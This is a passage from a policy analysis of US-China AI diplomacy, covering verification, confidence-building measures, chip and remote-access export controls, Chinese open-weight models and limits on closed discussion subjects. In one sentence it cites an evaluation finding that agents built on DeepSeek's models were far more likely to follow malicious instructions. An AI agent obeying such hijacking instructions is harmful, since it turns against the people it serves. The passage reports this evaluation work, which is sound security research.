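War on the Rocks predicts that AI will make this bargain harder, because better methods of detecting cheating also reveal more secrets. For instance, electricity records precise enough to expose a hidden training run might also show when a weapons laboratory was busy. Opponents at home could then cite any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

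These schemes are less useful for checking limits on weapons than they first appear. Software that recognises ships can run on a small chip inside a drone, and training it takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that the schemes would monitor. A register of large training runs could help each government anticipate the other's next general model, but neither could use it to check whether a person approves each shot.

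Chinese researchers have begun to take part in this work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November by a group that includes scholars from both countries (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), looks for lessons in past cooperation. It treats verification as a way for the two countries to cooperate on more cross-border risks.

Preparation could start well before any agreement. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear verification to argue for doing the technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. There is a good precedent from 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed seismometers near the main Soviet test site while their governments were still arguing about monitoring. Two years later, the governments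 measured explosions at each other's sites.

### Promises to check and promises to declare

Negotiators can sort promises by asking what the other side would see on the day of a breach.

| Promise | What the other side can see | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice of exercises with drone swarms | The exercise, and whether notice came | Very little |
| Acknowledge an incident message within 30 minutes | When the reply arrives | Whether the later explanation is true |
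| Let no uncrewed boat use force unless a person orders it | Whether the boat used force | Whether anyone gave the order |
| Declare large training runs | Data centres and their power supply | What the computers were doing |
| Never use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3 | An intrusion, if its engineers find one | Who or what was responsible |
| Keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing | Everything |
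| Spend a minimum time reviewing each target | Almost nothing | Everything |

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the September 2026 arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. By that standard, a communication channel succeeds if officials answer it, even if neither government gives up anything.

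In June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other's country. Neither side could verify compliance because it could not see the other's targeting data, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. If both sides kept the promise, a missile launched by accident was less likely to hit a city, but neither side could safely base its defence plans on the promise.

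A declaration can also change behaviour inside the government that makes it. Officers need orders that match the published rule, lawyers can object to a weapon that does not fit it, and foreign diplomats can ask about it at every meeting. This works only if both countries agree on what the words mean. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Each defence ministry could also give the other a one-page list each year of the kinds of instruction it has issued to carry out its promises, without naming any system. The list might be false, but a ministry's failure to produce one would give the other side some evidence about whether it was keeping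 those promises.

### The case against unverifiable promises

Ronald Reagan often quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", about arms control with Moscow. David Sacks, a leading adviser to Trump on AI, told Fox News in September that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He said that China had already rejected slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and that a deal would let China win.

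Besides Chinese cheating, critics of such deals fear that a promise foreigners cannot check could in practice restrain only Washington. In an open country such a promise still has some force, because members of Congress can hold hearings, engineers talk to reporters and judges can order the government to release documents. CNN, for example, revealed that a chatbot's report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship. A similar mistake by Chinese officers would probably never reach the Chinese press. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, sees this pattern in trade (NIPP, 2026). It argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to stop others from enforcing their terms, while its partners treat treaties as law. It expects Chinese proposals on AI regulation to put the United States at a similar disadvantage.

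The critics' best historical example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

But President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty, largely because the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear arms. The Soviet programme was dangerous, but an American one would not have made the United States safer from it. A government loses little by promising to do what it would do anyway, as with the nuclear pledge of 2024 or the draft rule on uncrewed boats. The critics are right, however, that a limit on training advanced models would need verification first.

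Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more optimistic even about advanced models, because they consider mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. Much depends on what each government expects from winning. If the country in the lead expects a decisive and lasting advantage, it gains by cheating whatever its rival does, so its promise is worthless without verification. If both countries would rather hold back together than win a dangerous race alone, neither has much reason to cheat, though each still needs some evidence that the other shares this preference. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Lonergan quotes, suggests that he expects a lasting advantage. Xi's government wants to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology in its current five-year plan, and its expectations are not obviously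 different from Trump's.

Chinese commentators have a similar complaint about the United States. Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that its safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. A Chinese official could add that American openness does not make American promises last, since Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. Each side therefore has reason to think that an unverifiable promise would bind it more than the other.

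### Small yard, high fence

Security lines can also spread, and American chip controls are the best-documented case. Jake Sullivan, as Biden's national security adviser, described Washington's policy on sensitive technology as a "small yard" with a "high fence". The government would strictly protect a few militarily important technologies and leave the rest of trade alone. Xiao's closed areas rest on the same idea and are useful only if they stay small. In her reply to Sisson, she wrote that the American fences had not made the world safer.

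The "yard" of technology under US export controls has grown. The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later, the Commerce Department added less powerful chips and more kinds of equipment, and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop China from buying through third parties. Mondaq's legal commentary on those rules, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, also describes the yard as growing.

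In September 2025 Commerce extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by a listed firm, to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. According to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*, this was the first major expansion in how the list applies since 1997, and by one estimate it would affect thousands of subsidiaries. China's commerce ministry called it "extremely egregious". Six weeks later, after trade talks, Washington suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, as Swanson explained in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). Restrictions can therefore be rolled back, but Washington suspended this one as a concession in a trade bargain, and officials preparing for new talks should check whether it is in force again.

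The November 2026 rule on remote access closed another gap. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a foreign data centre. Commerce had previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, because nothing was shipped to the customer. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the department's authority.

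Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts serving such customers. Shipments of advanced chips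 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences too.

The limit is low compared with what leading companies use. At the precision most common in training, 750 H100 chips running at full speed would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which Biden's order required companies to report a general model. But adapting an existing model, or running one for many users, takes far less computing power than training it from scratch. The Commerce Department also had a straightforward reason for the rule, since controls on chip sales achieve little if anyone can rent the same chips across the border.

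It is debatable whether this expanded the controls or only closed gaps in them. The chips are largely ones that Washington already controlled, and Commerce called the change "a logical extension of existing controls". Yet an American rule now governs what a Malaysian company may do with machines it already owns. In the other direction, Commerce formally withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it had never enforced.

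Evasion has driven much of the growth in controls. Each control leads to ways around it, and closing them extends the rules to more companies and countries, so Washington could hardly promise to write no new rules. It could more easily promise to tell Beijing before bringing new subjects under security controls. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times (2026) that China wants to shorten the list of problems and manage differences as they arise. Advance notice would help the two sides manage differences, if not shorten the list.

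The customer checks could help with verification. Data centres will have to find out who uses their chips, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there must disclose their chip imports and power use. An agreement to declare large training runs would need the same kind of records. The information now goes mainly to American suppliers and officials, so Beijing is likely to regard its collection as surveillance.

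### Copied models and Chinese open-weight models

In 2026, American security lines spread from chips to AI models. On 24 April, the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to warn other governments about Chinese "extraction and distillation" of American models, according to the introduction to a reprint of Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026). Accusations against named companies followed in September.

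The security argument against copying models is that it gives a competitor much of the benefit of expensive research and undermines the chip controls. A copied model might also help with cyberattacks, disinformation or military work. Xiao answers that distillation is a common technique with an unclear legal status, that American companies have used similar methods on each other, and that Washington has turned a commercial dispute into a matter of national security. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* calls the copying campaigns serious and supports preventing them, but notes that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations. If so, stopping the copying would not stop Chinese progress, and disappointed officials might look for something else to restrict.

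*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report CNAS published in June, makes the broadest security case. Daniel Remler examined seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, whose models anyone can download. He sorts the dangers into three fields: military and cyber operations, censorship and espionage, and economic dependence. These dangers reach the United States either because the Communist Party uses the systems directly or because the systems spread so widely that other countries come to depend on them. He wants Washington to judge Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model does it better.

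Remler cites a US government evaluation from September 2025, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He also points to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and to the policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to give the armed forces access to commercial technology. He concedes that practical friction slows this down, but holds that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse the party.

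His "red lines" are thresholds at which a Chinese model endangers American security. Washington would draw them alone, so they are not closed areas or prohibited acts agreed with Beijing. His remedies are milder than the title suggests. CNAS asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and twice-yearly reports on China's AI industry. It also wants security alerts, testing guidance for cloud companies, a classified testing programme and monthly meetings with allies. None of these requires a ban, and better public tests would give delegates something to discuss. Five weeks before the report, Remler and Stokes had urged Trump to talk to Xi about military AI, so a severe view of Chinese AI is compatible with support for dialogue.

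The premise that any Chinese company can function as an instrument of the state is a fair reading of the law, but it applies as much to a Chinese hospital scanner or translation app as to a model that writes attack code. Officials who used it alone to decide what to restrict would have no clear place to stop. Remler's focus on measured abilities provides a limit, and policymakers would do well to use both.

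Others in Washington already want to go further. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, warning that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). In RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) would rather compete by supporting American open models and adjusting export controls. They regard national security as only one part of the rivalry.

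### China's lines

On 16 October 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website, app or programming interface, so it would still allow the kind of remote access that Washington restricted a month later. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

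China's commerce ministry said that one aim of its export rules was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Its case resembles the American one, since a government that believes its laboratories have valuable or dangerous methods has reason to know who receives them. But the rules could make it harder for the two sides to talk. ChinaTalk reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. A Chinese engineer who wanted to explain an unpublished method for controlling agents might then need to settle legal questions about both secrecy and exports before travelling.

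China's warnings about American software are both practical and political. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued in September that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could turn software flaws into weapons against China's critical infrastructure. That fear was reasonable, since the Associated Press reports that an American security firm had recently discovered AI vulnerabilities in WeChat, the app that much of China uses for messages and payments. Chen's political warning was about people "with ulterior motives" using AI. It could cover almost any foreign chatbot that answers questions about Chinese history, so, like the American premise about Chinese companies, it has no limit.

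Xiao's warning against ever-growing boundaries applies to both Washington and Beijing. In April she wrote that "excessive securitisation" could split the world's technology into rival blocs, raise costs and slow innovation. She added that it would make international cooperation harder just as dialogue on military AI and infrastructure security became more urgent. She was writing about Washington, but Beijing's draft controls came six months later. A Chinese official who agrees with her could fairly ask how many of the 23 technologies need to be on the list.

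### Keeping the closed list short

Export controls are separate from closed areas, so Washington can refuse to sell a chip and still discuss how to test the models that run on it. In practice, controlled technologies tend to become closed subjects too, because any conversation about a newly controlled technology involves licences, lawyers and nervous employers. The procedure for sorting subjects makes this worse, since the stricter government's choice prevails and either side can close a subject without giving a reason.

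A few rules could keep the list of closed subjects short. Each closure could lapse after a year unless the government that requested it asks again, so that no subject stays closed through neglect. Each government could have a fixed number of closures, perhaps five, and have to reopen one before adding a sixth. The subjects would need to be narrow, or a ministry would use a single closure to cover all of "military AI". The two sides could also name a few subjects that neither may close, such as the incident channel and the meaning of agreed terms.

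The limit would sometimes frustrate officials. A government that discovered a new danger might want to close a sixth subject immediately, and its officials would resent having to choose which subjects to keep closed. The government could still decline to answer questions, but it could not turn every refusal into a permanent rule.

### Contingency plans

Some cooperation will be impossible for now, but planners can avoid ruling it out for later. According to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a 2026 RAND paper on contingency planning assumes that keeping open the option of later engagement with China serves American interests, and proposes five possible lines of effort for doing so. "Assurance" here means evidence that a system behaves as its makers intend.

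Sceptics can accept that premise more easily than a call for cooperation. Someone who thinks Beijing would cheat today can still agree that Washington might want a deal after a serious accident, and that it would be foolish to start from nothing. Keeping the option of a deal open could mean maintaining expert contacts, testing verification tools at home, or drafting an incident form for future use. Officials who want to keep that option also have a reason not to close subjects to discussion unnecessarily, since later negotiators might need them.

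Such preparation has to be deliberate. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) predicts that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) would give both countries reasons to reduce risks together, but warns that progress "will not emerge organically". Even Chris McGuire, who favours maximum pressure, said after the September summit that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, according to VOA. He also thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow.

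### A test for an understanding

Officials have an interest in reporting success, so a joint Track 2 group would be a better judge of whether an understanding is working. It could ask five questions once a year.

| Question | Sign that the understanding holds | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone answer the incident channel? | Both desks reply to surprise drills on time, even during a dispute over Taiwan | A desk goes silent, or waits for political approval to acknowledge a message |
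| Do crews follow the agreed rules? | Officers review real encounters and correct mistakes | An uncrewed craft uses force and its owner will not discuss it |
| Is there anything behind the declarations? | Each defence ministry can describe the orders it has issued | Leaders repeat the same sentence every year and no orders follow |
| Is the closed list stable? | Some subjects reopen, and new closures are narrow | The list grows every year, or whole fields replace narrow subjects |
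| Do the talks survive new trade controls? | The other side hears first, and technical staff still attend | Meetings lapse after each new control, or lawyers stop delegates from discussing published work |

Washington could act on several of these without waiting for Beijing. It could require AI companies to report serious incidents quickly, and it could confirm in writing that delegates need no licence to discuss published test methods. Beijing could name the office that will answer messages on the channel, put the Shenzhen promise about military decisions into a Chinese text, and tell its researchers which parts of the 23 technologies they may discuss abroad. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it, so each government should be able to say who reads the messages it receives.

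A year without alerts would be hard to interpret, because there may have been no serious accidents or both governments may have kept theirs secret. The Track 2 group could compare the channel's record with incidents that companies, journalists and security firms had made public. If a Chinese hospital or an American power company had suffered a well-documented AI failure that began in the other country, and neither government had sent a message, the channel would be failing even if duty officers answered every drill promptly.
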